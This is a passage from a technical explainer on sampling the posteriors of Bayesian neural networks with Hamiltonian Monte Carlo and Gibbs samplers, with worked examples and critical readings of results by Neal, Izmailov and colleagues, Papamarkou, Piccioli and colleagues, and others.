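$$p\leftarrow p-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\nabla L(w),\qquad w_i\leftarrow w_i+\varepsilon\,p_i/m_i,\qquad p\leftarrow p-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\nabla L(w).$$

3. Call the end point $(w^*,p^*)$. Move to $w^*$ with probability $\min\big(1,\,e^{H(w,p)-H(w^*,p^*)}\big)$. Otherwise stay at $w$, as in the Metropolis rule.

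The last momentum half-step of each leapfrog step uses the same gradient as the first half-step of the next. A long trajectory therefore requires computing about one gradient over the whole training set, or one epoch, per leapfrog step.

Here is one step on the simplest possible target, a standard normal distribution for a single weight, with mass 1. The loss is $w^2/2$ and its gradient is $w$. Start at position 1 with momentum 0.5 and take a step of 0.2:

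- The first half-step changes the momentum to $0.5-0.1\times1=0.4$.
- The weight moves to $1+0.2\times0.4=1.08$.
- The second half-step changes the momentum to $0.4-0.1\times1.08=0.292$.

The energy was $0.5+0.125=0.625$ and is now $0.5832+0.0426=0.6258$. The probability of accepting the move is $e^{-0.0008}$, or 0.999.

Frictionless motion keeps the total energy constant, so an exact simulation would never produce a rejection. The accept-or-reject test corrects for the error from moving in finite steps. The test can be this simple because leapfrog steps exactly preserve two other properties of the real motion. They are reversible, so if you flip the momentum at the end and take the same number of steps, you return to the start. They also map any small region of starting points to a region of equal volume, so the probabilities need no adjustment for stretching.

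Euler's method, which updates position and momentum together from their old values, does not preserve volume. When Neal tried it on the standard normal with a step size of 0.3, the trajectory spiralled outwards, although the true path is a circle. The leapfrog trajectory with the same step size was indistinguishable from the circle on his plot.

The fresh momentum in part 1 lets the chain reach different energy levels. Without it, $H$ would stay nearly constant and $L$ could not rise much above the initial value of $H$.

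### Leapfrog steps and gradient descent with momentum

Gradient descent with momentum keeps a running velocity $v$ and updates it with a learning rate $\eta$ and a decay factor $\mu$, typically 0.9:

$$v\leftarrow\mu v-\eta\nabla L(w),\qquad w\leftarrow w+v.$$

In the middle of an HMC trajectory, with unit masses and $v=\varepsilon p$, consecutive leapfrog steps follow the same two-line update as gradient descent with momentum, with $\eta=\varepsilon^2$ and $\mu=1$. Momentum of $\mu=0.9$ shrinks the velocity by a tenth at every step, so the weights settle near a minimum, whereas with $\mu=1$ nothing damps the motion and the weights keep moving until the trajectory ends.

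The learning rate is also much smaller than people use in training. Izmailov and colleagues took leapfrog steps of 0.00001 on CIFAR-10, equivalent to a learning rate of $10^{-10}$ on the summed loss, or about 0.000004 on the loss averaged over their 40,960 training images. The other differences are the full-batch gradients, the random restarts of the momentum and the accept-or-reject test at the end.

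HMC with a single leapfrog step per trajectory is called the Langevin method. Each trajectory is then one step of gradient descent with learning rate $\varepsilon^2/2$, plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\varepsilon$. Because the method changes direction at random every step, it moves in a random walk and typically covers a distance proportional to $\sqrt n$ in $n$ steps, whereas a long trajectory that keeps its direction covers a distance proportional to $n$.

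Neal compared HMC with random-walk Metropolis on a Gaussian with 100 independent variables, whose standard deviations ran from 0.01 to 1.00. He gave both methods the same computing time and nearly optimal settings. HMC estimated the means with roughly a tenth of the error, except for the few variables with the smallest standard deviations.

HMC's advantage over random-walk Metropolis grows with the number of variables. In Neal's analysis of targets built from $d$ independent variables, HMC needs a number of leapfrog steps proportional to $d^{1/4}$ to reach a nearly independent point, while random-walk Metropolis needs a number of proposals proportional to $d$. Going from one variable to 239,370 multiplies the number of leapfrog steps by about 22 and the number of proposals by 239,370. The weights of a real network are far from independent, so this comparison is only a rough guide.

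### How long a trajectory should be

If a trajectory is too short, successive samples resemble each other. If it is too long, the path curves back and wastes gradients. For a single Gaussian weight with standard deviation $\alpha$, the exact motion from $w_0$ with momentum $p_0$ is

$$w(t)=w_0\cos(t/\alpha)+\alpha\,p_0\sin(t/\alpha).$$

At time $\tau=\pi\alpha/2$, a quarter of a full cycle, the cosine is 0 and the sine is 1. The new weight is then $\alpha p_0$, which depends only on the random momentum, so one trajectory gives an independent sample.

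Izmailov and colleagues used this formula for whole networks, with the prior's standard deviation as $\alpha$. On CIFAR-10 the prior variance was 1/5, so the standard deviation was 0.4472 and the trajectory length was $\pi\times0.4472/2=0.70248$. With a step size of 0.00001, each sample took 70,248 leapfrog steps, about as many passes through the data as 140 ordinary training runs of 500 epochs. On the IMDB film reviews, a prior variance of 1/40 and the same step size gave 24,836 steps per sample.

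The formula would be exact if the posterior were a round Gaussian with the prior's width. As evidence for it, Izmailov and colleagues estimated each weight's standard deviation from their samples and found that most were close to the prior's and a few were much larger. Because they checked weights one at a time, they would have missed any combination of weights that the data constrain tightly. Such combinations still allow a trajectory of this length, but they require small steps along it.

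They also tested trajectory lengths from a quarter to one and a half times the recommended value on CIFAR-10. Accuracy and log predictive density improved with longer trajectories, and the recommended length did well on both and on calibration. With the number of samples fixed, though, a longer trajectory also uses more computation, so some improvement was to be expected.

### How large a step should be

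The narrowest direction of the posterior limits the step size. For one Gaussian weight with standard deviation $\sigma$ and mass 1, leapfrog trajectories stay bounded if $\varepsilon<2\sigma$ and diverge above that. At $\varepsilon=2.5\sigma$, the distance from the centre eventually quadruples at every step. The trajectory has to be long enough to cross the widest direction, so the number of steps depends on the ratio of the largest standard deviation to the smallest. In Neal's 100-variable example that ratio was 100, and he used 150 steps.

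Below the stability limit, the energy error usually oscillates without accumulating along the trajectory, so the choice of step size hardly depends on the trajectory length. In his 2022 talk, Neal plotted the error along 100 leapfrog steps of a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, and it stayed within about 0.3. But errors add up across variables, so larger problems need smaller steps. In his analysis of independent variables, the most efficient step size is the one at which the sampler accepts about 65% of proposals.

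Izmailov and colleagues ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on their ResNet-20 for 50 iterations at each of four step sizes. The number of leapfrog steps in the second column follows from a trajectory length of 0.70248.

| Step size | Leapfrog steps per sample | Average acceptance probability | Log predictive density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 70,248 | 72.2% | −0.331 |
| 0.00005 | 14,050 | 46.3% | −0.341 |
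| 0.0001 | 7,025 | 22.2% | −0.341 |
| 0.0005 | 1,405 | 12.5% | −0.895 |

A step fifty times as large cut the acceptance probability from 72.2% to 12.5% and ruined the predictions. However, these runs skipped the accept-or-reject test. The chains moved to every end point, and the researchers recorded the probability that the test would have accepted it. Neal's analysis implies that the average energy error grows with the fourth power of the step size. A fivefold step would therefore multiply the error by 625 and reduce an acceptance rate of 72% to practically zero, not to the recorded 46%. The recorded percentages are thus a doubtful guide to what a correct run would do.

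Taken at face value, these figures would even favour a larger step size. At 0.00001 the sampler needs about 97,000 leapfrog steps per accepted proposal ($70{,}248/0.722$), and at 0.00005 only about 30,000. The main reasons to use the smallest step size are its better log predictive density and the lower risk of the chain getting stuck where the landscape is steep.

Smooth activations raised acceptance for Izmailov and colleagues, and Klein (2025) reports in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* that the choice of activation function strongly influences convergence when training Bayesian networks by MCMC.

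### Choosing the trajectory length automatically

For most problems there is no formula for the trajectory length, and Neal recommends trial and error, starting with about 100 leapfrog steps and trying 1,000 if successive samples are still strongly correlated. Hoffman and Gelman (2011), in *The No-U-Turn Sampler*, removed this choice by extending the trajectory forwards and backwards in time until it starts to double back on itself. According to *Towards practical PDMP sampling* (2025), the widely used statistics program Stan uses a version of this method, which has helped make HMC the usual choice for general Bayesian work.

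*ATLAS* (2024) defines a U-turn as a step that ends closer to the starting point than it began. In the worked example above, the first three steps take the weight from 1 to 1.08, 1.117 and 1.109. The third position is closer to 1 than the second, so the trajectory stops after two steps. The sampler then proposes a point along the path. It must also simulate the reverse trajectory from the proposed point, because the acceptance test uses the probability of choosing the old point from the new one.

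Automatic stopping reduces tuning, but the narrowest direction still determines the step size, so a deep network that needs tens of thousands of leapfrog steps to cross its posterior would still need that many.

### Neal's ways of speeding up the sampler

Neal's talk lists several refinements, and his 2011 chapter explains most of them in detail.

**Separate step sizes.** With one step size for all weights, the narrowest direction limits the step for every weight. If one weight has a standard deviation of 0.01 and another of 1, the common step must be below 0.02, and the wide weight needs at least 79 steps to complete a quarter-cycle. If each weight has a step proportional to its own scale $s_i$, both can complete a quarter-cycle in a handful of steps. This is equivalent to giving weight $i$ a mass of $1/s_i^2$.

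Neal estimates the step sizes from approximate second derivatives of the log posterior. For example, a weight on an input with typically large values needs a smaller step. The step sizes must not depend on the current weights or the hidden units' actual values, because the reversed trajectory would then use different steps and fail to retrace its path. Neal therefore calculates typical values of the hidden units from the current prior scales, which he holds fixed during each trajectory.

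Izmailov and colleagues used the same step size for every weight and kept the prior scales fixed. Neal was puzzled that the prior variance had so little effect on their results, and wanted to repeat the work with better step sizes and variable prior scales.

**Windows of states.** The energy error can oscillate quickly along a trajectory, so a single end point may fall on a peak. If the energy alternates between two values that differ by 1, a trajectory that starts low and ends high has only a 37% chance of acceptance. Neal therefore compares the total probability of a group of states at the start of the trajectory with that of an equally large group at the end. If half the states in each group have the higher energy, the totals are equal and the sampler always accepts the end group. It then picks one state from the accepted group in proportion to its probability.

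To keep the procedure reversible, the current state must be at a random position in the first group, so the simulation runs a few steps backwards as well as forwards. The procedure made HMC at least twice as efficient on Gaussians with very unequal widths. In high dimensions, it raised the acceptance rate at the best step size to about 85%.

**Partial momentum renewal.** Instead of drawing a completely new momentum, the sampler can mix the old one with noise:

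$$p'=a\,p+\sqrt{1-a^2}\;z,$$

where $z$ is a fresh random momentum and $a$ lies between 0 and 1. With $a=0.9$, most of the direction survives, so several short trajectories in a row behave like a long one. The gain for a plain HMC run is small. Kennedy and Pendleton found only a modest constant factor on Gaussian targets. Its main use is to leave more frequent opportunities to update the prior scales between trajectories. After a rejection the momentum must reverse, which sends the chain back the way it came, so this method needs a very low rejection rate.

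A leapfrog step can consist of $K$ smaller steps, each using the gradient on a different $1/K$ of the training examples. If the data are redundant, each part gives nearly the same gradient as the whole, and the chain moves farther per pass through the data. This resembles minibatch training, except that the acceptance test still uses the exact energy on all the data. Neal's original order of the parts is not symmetric, so the sampler must shuffle them for every trajectory to make the reverse path equally likely.

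Early in a run, the chain is far from the posterior, so exact sampling has no benefit yet. Neal skipped the accept-or-reject test during this phase and turned it on later, and Izmailov and colleagues also left it out of their burn-in.

### Splitting the data symmetrically

Neal suspected that a symmetric order of the data parts might work better. Cobb and Jalaian (2020) built such a method in *Scaling Hamiltonian Monte Carlo Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks with Symmetric Splitting*. Each leapfrog step goes through the parts in order and then in reverse, moving the weights a little between one part and the next. With two parts, a leapfrog step consists of a half-step of momentum from part 1, half of the weight movement, two half-steps of momentum from part 2, the other half of the movement, and a final half-step of momentum from part 1. This sequence is the same in reverse, so the method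 doesn't need to shuffle the parts.

They compared it with other versions of HMC, at the same step size and with 30 leapfrog steps per trajectory in the first two tests. The table gives acceptance rates.

| Task | Ordinary HMC | Shuffled splitting | Symmetric splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional regression, 4 parts | 63% | 73% | 88% |
| FashionMNIST, 3 parts | 76% | 66% | 89% |
| 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 10 parts | 74% | 60% | 83% |

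The comparison does not account for the computation in each step. Even if the code reuses every gradient it can, symmetric splitting into $M$ parts takes $2-2/M$ passes through the data per leapfrog step, compared with one for ordinary HMC. For the regression task that is 1.5 passes, but the effective sample size (the number of independent draws that would be as informative as the chain) rose only from 6.9 to 7.7, so ordinary HMC produced more effective samples per pass. The same holds for the other two tasks, where the effective sample size rose by 2% and 15% while the computation rose by a third and by 80%.

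Cobb and Jalaian also stress that splitting saves memory. Ordinary HMC on 48,000 FashionMNIST images used 7,928 of the 7,982 megabytes on their graphics card, and splitting would let the same card handle 144,000 images. But computing the ordinary gradient in pieces and adding them up saves as much memory and leaves the algorithm unchanged. They also tested this version, and it behaved like ordinary HMC.

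Symmetric HMC was tested on identifying nine classes of vehicle from 223 microphone recordings. Ordinary HMC ran out of memory on this task unless the training data was cut by 53%. Averaged over seven random splits of the data, symmetric HMC reached 84.4% accuracy, against 82.6% for a stochastic-gradient version of HMC and 80.3% for gradient descent. The standard deviations across splits were two to three points, so the results are weak evidence that symmetric HMC is more accurate than the stochastic-gradient version. The experiment shows that full-data HMC on a small convolutional network can run on one laptop graphics card.

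### Neal's run on CIFAR-10

Neal also tested a larger network on CIFAR-10, using 45,000 images for training and 5,000 for validation. The network had three convolutional and four fully connected hidden layers, with 239,370 weights. The 500 iterations, each making 200 passes through the training images, took 11 days on a single graphics card. The sampler applied the accept-or-reject test only after the first 300 iterations, which were inexact.

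Neal's whole run made 100,000 passes through the data, hardly more than Izmailov and colleagues used per accepted sample, counting rejected proposals. The two networks differ, so these counts do not measure the samplers' relative efficiency. Neal's iterations were also much shorter, and successive samples were probably more alike. He reported validation error for averages over 1, 50 and 250 iterations. Only 200 iterations used the exact method, so every average over 250 includes some from the inexact phase. The run shows that HMC can train a network of this size on modest hardware, but it is too short to establish that the chain reached the posterior.

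Neal used the same card for a much longer run on a smaller problem, the molecule data with 1,776 features. With a network of 17,457 weights and 3,000 training examples, he completed 4,000 iterations of 2,500 leapfrog steps each in 10 hours.

### How a run goes wrong

An unstable step size is usually easy to spot. The energy grows exponentially along the trajectory, the sampler rejects nearly every proposal, and the output repeats the same weights. Reducing the step size fixes the instability.

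Instability in only part of the posterior is more dangerous. Neal notes that the stability limit can differ between regions of substantial probability. If someone tunes the step size in a smooth region, the chain may almost never enter a steeper one, and all its diagnostics will look normal. If it does enter, it rejects almost every proposal to leave and stays there for a very long time. A long stretch of identical samples in an otherwise normal run is therefore a warning, and discarding that stretch would make the error worse. Neal's remedy is to draw the step size at random for each trajectory, so that small steps occur now and then. The step size must stay fixed within a trajectory, because changing it there makes the energy error accumulate like a random walk.

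When the steps are too small or the trajectories too short, nearly every proposal is accepted, which looks good, but the chain moves slowly. This shows up as strong correlation between successive values of slowly changing quantities such as the loss and the prior scales.

A trajectory can also return to where it began. In Neal's 100-variable example, 150 steps of 0.013 give a trajectory length of 1.95, which is almost exactly a full cycle for a variable with standard deviation 0.31 and half a cycle for one with 0.62. A full cycle returns the variable to its old value, and half a cycle only changes its sign. Those two variables therefore barely changed in absolute value from one iteration to the next, while the others moved freely. Varying the step size by 20% either way fixed this. Monitoring only the loss can miss such a fault.

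Rounding errors can also interfere with the acceptance test. The test depends on a difference of about 1 between two energies that may exceed 100,000, and single-precision numbers of that size are spaced about 0.008 apart. Lower temperatures magnify the energies, and Izmailov and colleagues found that they needed double precision to sample at low temperatures. Their specialised chips did not support it, so they ran those experiments on ordinary graphics cards. If rejections persist however small the step, rounding is a likely cause.

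HMC moves continuously through weight space, so, like other local samplers, it can get stuck on an isolated peak of probability. A chain confined to one peak can have a good acceptance rate, low correlation between samples and a steady loss. The problem shows up only when chains from different random starts settle on different values. Neal warns against simply pooling such chains, which would weight the peaks arbitrarily, as a deep ensemble does.

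## Running Gibbs samplers on a network

Gibbs sampling splits the unknowns into groups and redraws one group at a time from its exact distribution given the data and the current values of all the others. Suppose the unknowns are $a$ and $b$, and the current pair follows the posterior. Then $b$ follows its marginal posterior, and drawing a new $a$ from $p(a\mid b,D)$ gives a pair that again follows the posterior. The sampler therefore never rejects a move and has no step size to tune, unlike Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which moves every weight at once and then tests whether to keep the result.

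The method needs conditional distributions that a computer can draw from directly, and the weights of a network do not have them.

### Why the weights lack simple conditional distributions

In a linear regression with Gaussian noise, the log posterior is a quadratic function of any one weight while the others stay fixed, so each weight has a Gaussian conditional distribution. Now add a hidden unit, so that the output is $o=v\tanh(ux)$, and give the labels Gaussian noise with variance $\Delta$. With $u$ fixed, the model is still linear in $v$, and $v$ has a Gaussian conditional. With $v$ fixed, the log density of $u$ is

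$$-\frac{1}{2\Delta}\sum_{i=1}^n\big(y_i-v\tanh(ux_i)\big)^2-\frac{\alpha}{2}u^2+\text{constant}.$$

Each training example adds a different nonquadratic function of $u$ to the log conditional density, and the resulting distribution belongs to no standard family. Evaluating the density at a single value of $u$ takes a pass through the data. In a classifier, the softmax makes the log conditional density of $v$ nonquadratic as well.

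Dividing the weights into blocks does not help by itself. Papamarkou (2022), in *Approximate blocked Gibbs sampling for Bayesian neural networks*, points out that the known labels make the blocks depend on each other. If one hidden unit contributes more to an output, another must contribute less to fit the same label. Changing a first-layer weight also changes the inputs to every later layer, so updating even a few weights means running the network again.

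Researchers have used Gibbs sampling only for the prior scales, updated small blocks with Metropolis steps instead of exact draws, or changed the network so that its conditional distributions become simple.

### Redrawing the prior scales between trajectories

When the prior's scale is itself unknown, the sampler has to update it along with the weights. Suppose $m$ weights share a Gaussian prior with variance $\sigma^2$, and give $\sigma^2$ an inverse-gamma prior with shape $a_0$ and scale $b_0$, whose density is proportional to $(\sigma^2)^{-a_0-1}e^{-b_0/\sigma^2}$. Multiplying this by the density of the weights gives

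$$p(\sigma^2\mid w)\;\propto\;(\sigma^2)^{-(a_0+m/2)-1}\exp\!\Big(-\frac{b_0+\frac12\sum_j w_j^2}{\sigma^2}\Big),$$

which is another inverse-gamma distribution, with shape $a_0+m/2$ and scale $b_0+\tfrac12\sum_j w_j^2$. The likelihood has dropped out, because the labels affect the scale only through the weights. The draw needs the sum of the squared weights and no pass through the training data.

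The sampler alternates between redrawing the scales given the weights and running an HMC trajectory on the weights with the scales held fixed. Beam, Motsinger-Reif and Doyle (2014), in *Bayesian Neural Networks for Genetic Association Studies of Complex Disease*, took this scheme from Neal and used it to look for genetic variants that influence a disease. All the weights from one variant's input shared a variance, as in automatic relevance determination.

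Suppose a network has 20 hidden units, so each variant has 20 outgoing weights, and let $a_0=2$ and $b_0=0.1$. If one variant's weights are about 0.2 in magnitude, their squares sum to 0.8. Its new variance is then drawn from an inverse-gamma distribution with shape 12 and scale 0.5, which has a mean of 0.045. If another variant's weights are about 1 in magnitude, the scale is 10.1 and the mean is 0.92. In the next trajectory, the penalty on the first variant's squared weights will be about twenty times as strong as the penalty on the second's.

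The network is attractive for genetics because it can pick up interactions between variants without a search through every combination. With 1,000 variants, there are nearly half a million pairs. Beam and colleagues report that the method did well against common alternatives on a broad range of simulated genetic relationships.

The scales move slowly when groups are large. The standard deviation of an inverse-gamma draw, relative to its mean, is $1/\sqrt{\text{shape}-2}$. With $a_0=2$, that is 32% for a group of 20 weights but only 3% for a group of 2,304. The weights cannot grow or shrink much overall while their scale stays fixed, so both change in small steps. Neal's short trajectories with partial momentum renewal are meant to ease this problem.

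### Metropolis steps inside small blocks

Papamarkou kept the ordinary network and replaced the exact conditional draw with a Metropolis step. The sampler updates small blocks of weights in turn, because the Metropolis test almost always rejects random changes to thousands of weights at once.

For the MNIST digits, the network had 784 inputs, three hidden layers of 10 units and 10 outputs, which makes 8,180 weights. One block per layer would put 7,850 weights in the first block, and one block per unit would still put 785 in each first-layer block. Papamarkou therefore split each first-layer unit's weights into ten blocks of 78 or 79. Each unit in the later layers has only 11 incoming weights, which stayed in a single block. A sweep through the network takes 130 Metropolis tests.

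To save computation, each acceptance test used the loss on a random subset of the training images, without scaling it up to the full data set. Besides adding noise, a batch of 3,000 images out of 60,000 weakens the evidence by a factor of about 20, so the chain samples a much broader distribution than the posterior. For example, a move that raises the average loss by 0.001 per image raises the total by 3 on the batch, which gives a 5% chance of acceptance. On all 60,000 images it raises the total by 60, and the sampler would almost never accept it.

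The table gives test accuracy after 110,000 sweeps, with a single chain for each entry and predictions averaged over the last 10,000 sweeps.

| Images per test | MNIST | FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 85.99% | 71.50% |
| 1,800 | 89.01% | 80.07% |
| 3,000 | 90.75% | 80.89% |
| 4,200 | 90.43% | 79.17% |

Accuracy rose with batch size up to 3,000 images, then dropped at 4,200, which Papamarkou attributes to falling acceptance rates. Averaging over more of the chain helped a little. On MNIST, averaging over the last 1,000 sweeps gave 88.31% accuracy, and averaging over the last 30,000 gave 91.20%. The gains show that the additional states added useful variety and that 1,000 successive states were far from a representative sample.

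This sampler handles wide networks better than deep ones. Widening a layer adds blocks without enlarging them, and it did not lower acceptance rates. To test depth, Papamarkou fitted a network with six hidden layers of two units each to the exclusive-or problem, in which the label is whether exactly one of two noisy inputs is on. With the same proposal size in every layer, acceptance rates fell from 56% in the first hidden layer to 36% in the second and 27% in the third. On MNIST, smaller proposals in the deeper layers prevented this drop, but the weights moved less. The one output weight that Papamarkou plotted barely changed during the run, although its prior standard deviation was 3.2. The model average therefore contains little uncertainty about the last layer.

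The deeper network still predicted better on this problem, with a median accuracy of 98.88% over ten chains, against 86.75% for a network with one hidden layer. Using all 5,000 training examples in every acceptance test lowered the deep network's median to 86.92%, because some chains got stuck. Papamarkou also collected ten full-data chains with acceptance rates of at least 20%, which took 23 attempts, and nine of the ten reached 100% accuracy. Papamarkou warns that selecting chains this way biases the sample, but the result suggests that the lower median came from how the sampler moved and not from the posterior.

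Training on altered images caused a far larger drop. Randomly inverting the colours of MNIST images cut test accuracy to 36.87%, and on FashionMNIST rotation, blurring and inversion each gave less than 9%, worse than guessing. Papamarkou attributes the drop to data augmentation conflicting with the likelihood. However, each chain was trained only on altered images, tested on unaltered ones, and run with proposal sizes tuned on the original data. A mismatch between training and test images, or a chain that failed to move, could explain the drop just as well.

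The sampler needs a lot of computation for such a small network. Each test uses 3,000 images, so 110,000 sweeps of 130 tests process as many images as 715,000 passes through the training set, although changing a later layer requires recomputing only part of the network. Papamarkou concedes that gradient-based training gives better accuracy, and presents the experiment as evidence that chains far from convergence can still learn from data.

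### Adding noise around every activation

Piccioli, Troiani and Zdeborová (2023), in *Gibbs Sampling the Posterior of Neural Networks*, changed the model instead. Their network adds a little Gaussian noise to each unit twice, before and after the activation function. For example $i$, write $x_i^{(\ell)}$ for the activations entering weight layer $\ell$ and $z_i^{(\ell+1)}$ for the sums that come out of it, the pre-activations. Then

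$$z_i^{(\ell+1)}=W^{(\ell)}x_i^{(\ell)}+\text{noise of variance }\Delta_Z,\qquad x_i^{(\ell)}=F\big(z_i^{(\ell)}\big)+\text{noise of variance }\Delta_X .$$

The first activations $x_i^{(1)}$ are the inputs, and in regression the last pre-activations $z_i^{(L+1)}$ are the labels. Everything in between is unknown, so the sampler treats it like the weights. The augmented posterior is

$$p(W,Z,X\mid D)\propto p(W)\prod_{i=1}^n\Big[\prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\mathcal N\big(z_i^{(\ell+1)}\mid W^{(\ell)}x_i^{(\ell)},\Delta_Z I\big)\prod_{\ell=2}^{L}\mathcal N\big(x_i^{(\ell)}\mid F(z_i^{(\ell)}),\Delta_X I\big)\Big].$$

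Keeping the weights from each sample and ignoring $Z$ and $X$ gives samples from the posterior of the noisy network. The extra variables make each factor involve only neighbouring quantities. For example, conditional on the pre-activations it feeds, a first-layer weight does not depend on the label.

**Weights.** Consider the weights $w$ entering one unit. Let the rows of the matrix $X$ be the activations that feed the unit, one row per example, and let $z$ be the vector of its pre-activations. With prior precision $\alpha$ (the inverse of the prior variance), the log density is $-\lVert z-Xw\rVert^2/2\Delta_Z-\alpha\lVert w\rVert^2/2$. This is a linear regression, and completing the square gives a Gaussian with

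$$\text{covariance } \Sigma_W=\Big(\frac{X^\top X}{\Delta_Z}+\alpha I\Big)^{-1},\qquad \text{mean } \frac{1}{\Delta_Z}\,\Sigma_W X^\top z .$$

Suppose a unit has one weight and two examples, with inputs 1 and 2, pre-activations 0.9 and 2.2, noise variance 0.1 and prior precision 1. Then $X^\top X=1+4=5$, and the weight's conditional precision is $5/0.1+1=51$. Since $X^\top z=0.9+4.4=5.3$, the conditional mean is $53/51=1.04$, and the standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{51}=0.14$. The sampler draws the new weight from this Gaussian, regardless of the old weight.

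**Activations.** The activations of one layer for one example have two sources of information. They should be near $F(z^{(\ell)})$, and they should produce the next pre-activations $z^{(\ell+1)}$ when multiplied by the weights. Both terms are quadratic in $x$, so the conditional is Gaussian again:

$$\Sigma_X=\Big(\frac{W^\top W}{\Delta_Z}+\frac{I}{\Delta_X}\Big)^{-1},\qquad \text{mean } \Sigma_X\Big(\frac{F(z^{(\ell)})}{\Delta_X}+\frac{W^\top z^{(\ell+1)}}{\Delta_Z}\Big),$$

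where $W=W^{(\ell)}$. Suppose the input of 2 in the example is itself the activation of a hidden unit with $F(z)=2$, that the weight has just come out as 1.04, and that $\Delta_X$ is also 0.1. The precision is $1.04^2/0.1+1/0.1=20.8$, and the mean is $(20+22.9)/20.8=2.06$. The layer below favours 2, and the layer above favours $2.2/1.04=2.12$, so the new activation lands around a compromise.

**Pre-activations.** Here the activation function gets in the way, but only for one number at a time. Each unit and each example has its own density,

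$$p(z\mid\cdot)\propto\exp\Big[-\frac{(z-m)^2}{2\Delta_Z}-\frac{(F(z)-x)^2}{2\Delta_X}\Big],$$

where $m$ is the weighted sum from the layer below and $x$ is the unit's current activation. For a ReLU unit, $F(z)=0$ when $z$ is negative, so that side is a piece of a Gaussian with mean $m$ and variance $\Delta_Z$. On the positive side $F(z)=z$, and the two terms combine into a Gaussian with mean $(\Delta_X m+\Delta_Z x)/(\Delta_X+\Delta_Z)$ and variance $\Delta_X\Delta_Z/(\Delta_X+\Delta_Z)$. The sampler works out the probability of each side, picks one at random, and draws from that piece. With $m=0.2$, $x=0.1$ and both noise variances at 0.1, it picks the negative side about a third of the time, which switches the unit off for that example.

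None of this uses a gradient, so the method also works for a unit whose output is the sign of $z$. The slope of such a unit is zero almost everywhere, so it gives gradient descent and HMC no information.

One sweep of the sampler has the following steps:

1. Draw the first layer's weights given the inputs and the pre-activations $Z^{(2)}$.
2. For each later weight layer $\ell$ in turn, draw the activations $X^{(\ell)}$, then the weights $W^{(\ell)}$, then the pre-activations $Z^{(\ell)}$, each given the latest values of everything else.
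3. Record the weights and start again.

When any two of the three groups of variables (weights, pre-activations and activations) are fixed, the variables in the third group are independent across layers. A second version of the algorithm therefore updates all layers in parallel, and with enough processors its running time does not grow with depth.

For classification, Piccioli and colleagues use the multinomial probit model as the final step instead of a softmax. This model defines the label as the class with the largest noisy output. The sampler then redraws each class's output from a Gaussian truncated so that the true class keeps the largest output.

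### What the noise costs

The noise variances are part of the model, so changing them changes the posterior. Setting all of them to zero except the noise on the output recovers an ordinary network. The sampler becomes slow near that limit, because fixing the pre-activations leaves the weights almost no freedom. With a noise variance of 0.001 in the one-weight example, the standard deviation of each new draw falls from 0.14 to 0.014. The pre-activations also stay close to what the current weights predict, so each group limits how far the other can move.

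Theory for a simpler model makes this precise. Ascolani and Zanella (2026), in *Mixing times of data-augmentation Gibbs samplers for high-dimensional probit regression*, studied the same kind of sampler for a network with no hidden layer, two classes and a noise variance of 1. They proved that the number of sweeps needed to come within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the posterior is at most

$$(2+\Lambda)\,\log(K_0/\varepsilon),$$

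where $K_0$ is the starting distance, $\Lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of $XX^\top/\alpha$, and the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Rescaling the model shows that a noise variance of 0.1 multiplies $\Lambda$ by ten.

More data also raises the bound. For $n$ examples with $p$ random inputs, scaled so that the prior variance of the output is about 1, $\Lambda$ is close to $(1+\sqrt{n/p})^2$ when $n$ and $p$ are large. The factor in front of the logarithm is then 6 when there are as many examples as inputs, and 123 when there are a hundred times as many. Adding an intercept with its usual wide prior makes the bound grow in proportion to $n$. These figures are for the worst possible set of labels. The sampler may converge faster with typical labels, though simulations with random labels showed the same trends. The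 theorem does not cover hidden layers, but a deep network with noise contains a regression of this kind at every unit, so large data sets probably slow down sampling there too.

### Random gates and Pólya-Gamma variables

In the noise model, the pre-activation is the awkward step to sample because the activation function enters there. "Bow tie" networks avoid this difficulty with a random gate. A ReLU unit computes $\gamma z$, where the gate $\gamma$ is 1 if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. In a bow tie network, $\gamma$ is 1 with probability $1/(1+e^{-z/\tau})$, and the unit's activation is $\gamma z$ plus Gaussian noise of variance $\eta^2$. With $\tau=0.1$, the probability that $\gamma$ is 1 is 99.3% for $z=0.5$ and 62% for $z=0.05$. As $\tau$ and the noise go to zero, the unit becomes an ordinary ReLU. The name comes from the shape of the distribution of activations.

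Given the gate, the activation is linear in the weights. The probability of the gate is not, but Polson, Scott and Windle (2012), in *Bayesian inference for logistic models using Pólya-Gamma latent variables*, found a way around this. With $s=z/\tau$, the probability of a gate value $\gamma$ is

$$\frac{e^{\gamma s}}{1+e^{s}}=\frac12\,e^{(\gamma-\frac12)s}\int_0^\infty e^{-\omega s^2/2}\,p(\omega)\,d\omega ,$$

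where $\omega$ is a positive random number from the Pólya-Gamma distribution. If the sampler treats $\omega$ as one more unknown, the exponent is quadratic in $s$, and hence in the weights. The weights entering a unit then have a Gaussian conditional with precision

$$\alpha I+\sum_{i=1}^n\Big(\frac{\gamma_i}{\eta^2}+\frac{\omega_i}{\tau^2}\Big)x_ix_i^\top .$$

This is the same regression as before, except that each example has its own weight in the sum. The remaining conditionals are also simple. They are Pólya-Gamma for each $\omega_i$, Bernoulli for each gate and Gaussian for the activations.

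Polson and colleagues designed the method for logistic regression, so it also applies to the last layer of an ordinary two-class network, which is a logistic regression once the hidden activations are fixed. That layer's weights can then have Gaussian conditionals, with no need to replace softmax with probit.

Smith, Lawson and Linderman introduced augmented bow tie networks in *Bayesian Inference in Augmented Bow Tie Networks* (2021), with a highly parallel Gibbs sampler, and tested them on standard regression benchmarks as a proof of concept. Sheinkman and Wade used the model in *Variational Bayesian Bow tie Neural Networks with Shrinkage* (2025) but replaced the sampler with variational inference, arguing that MCMC can be prohibitively slow for large models and data sets. The model's simple conditionals were still useful because they also give closed-form updates for the variational approximation.

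### The comparison with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

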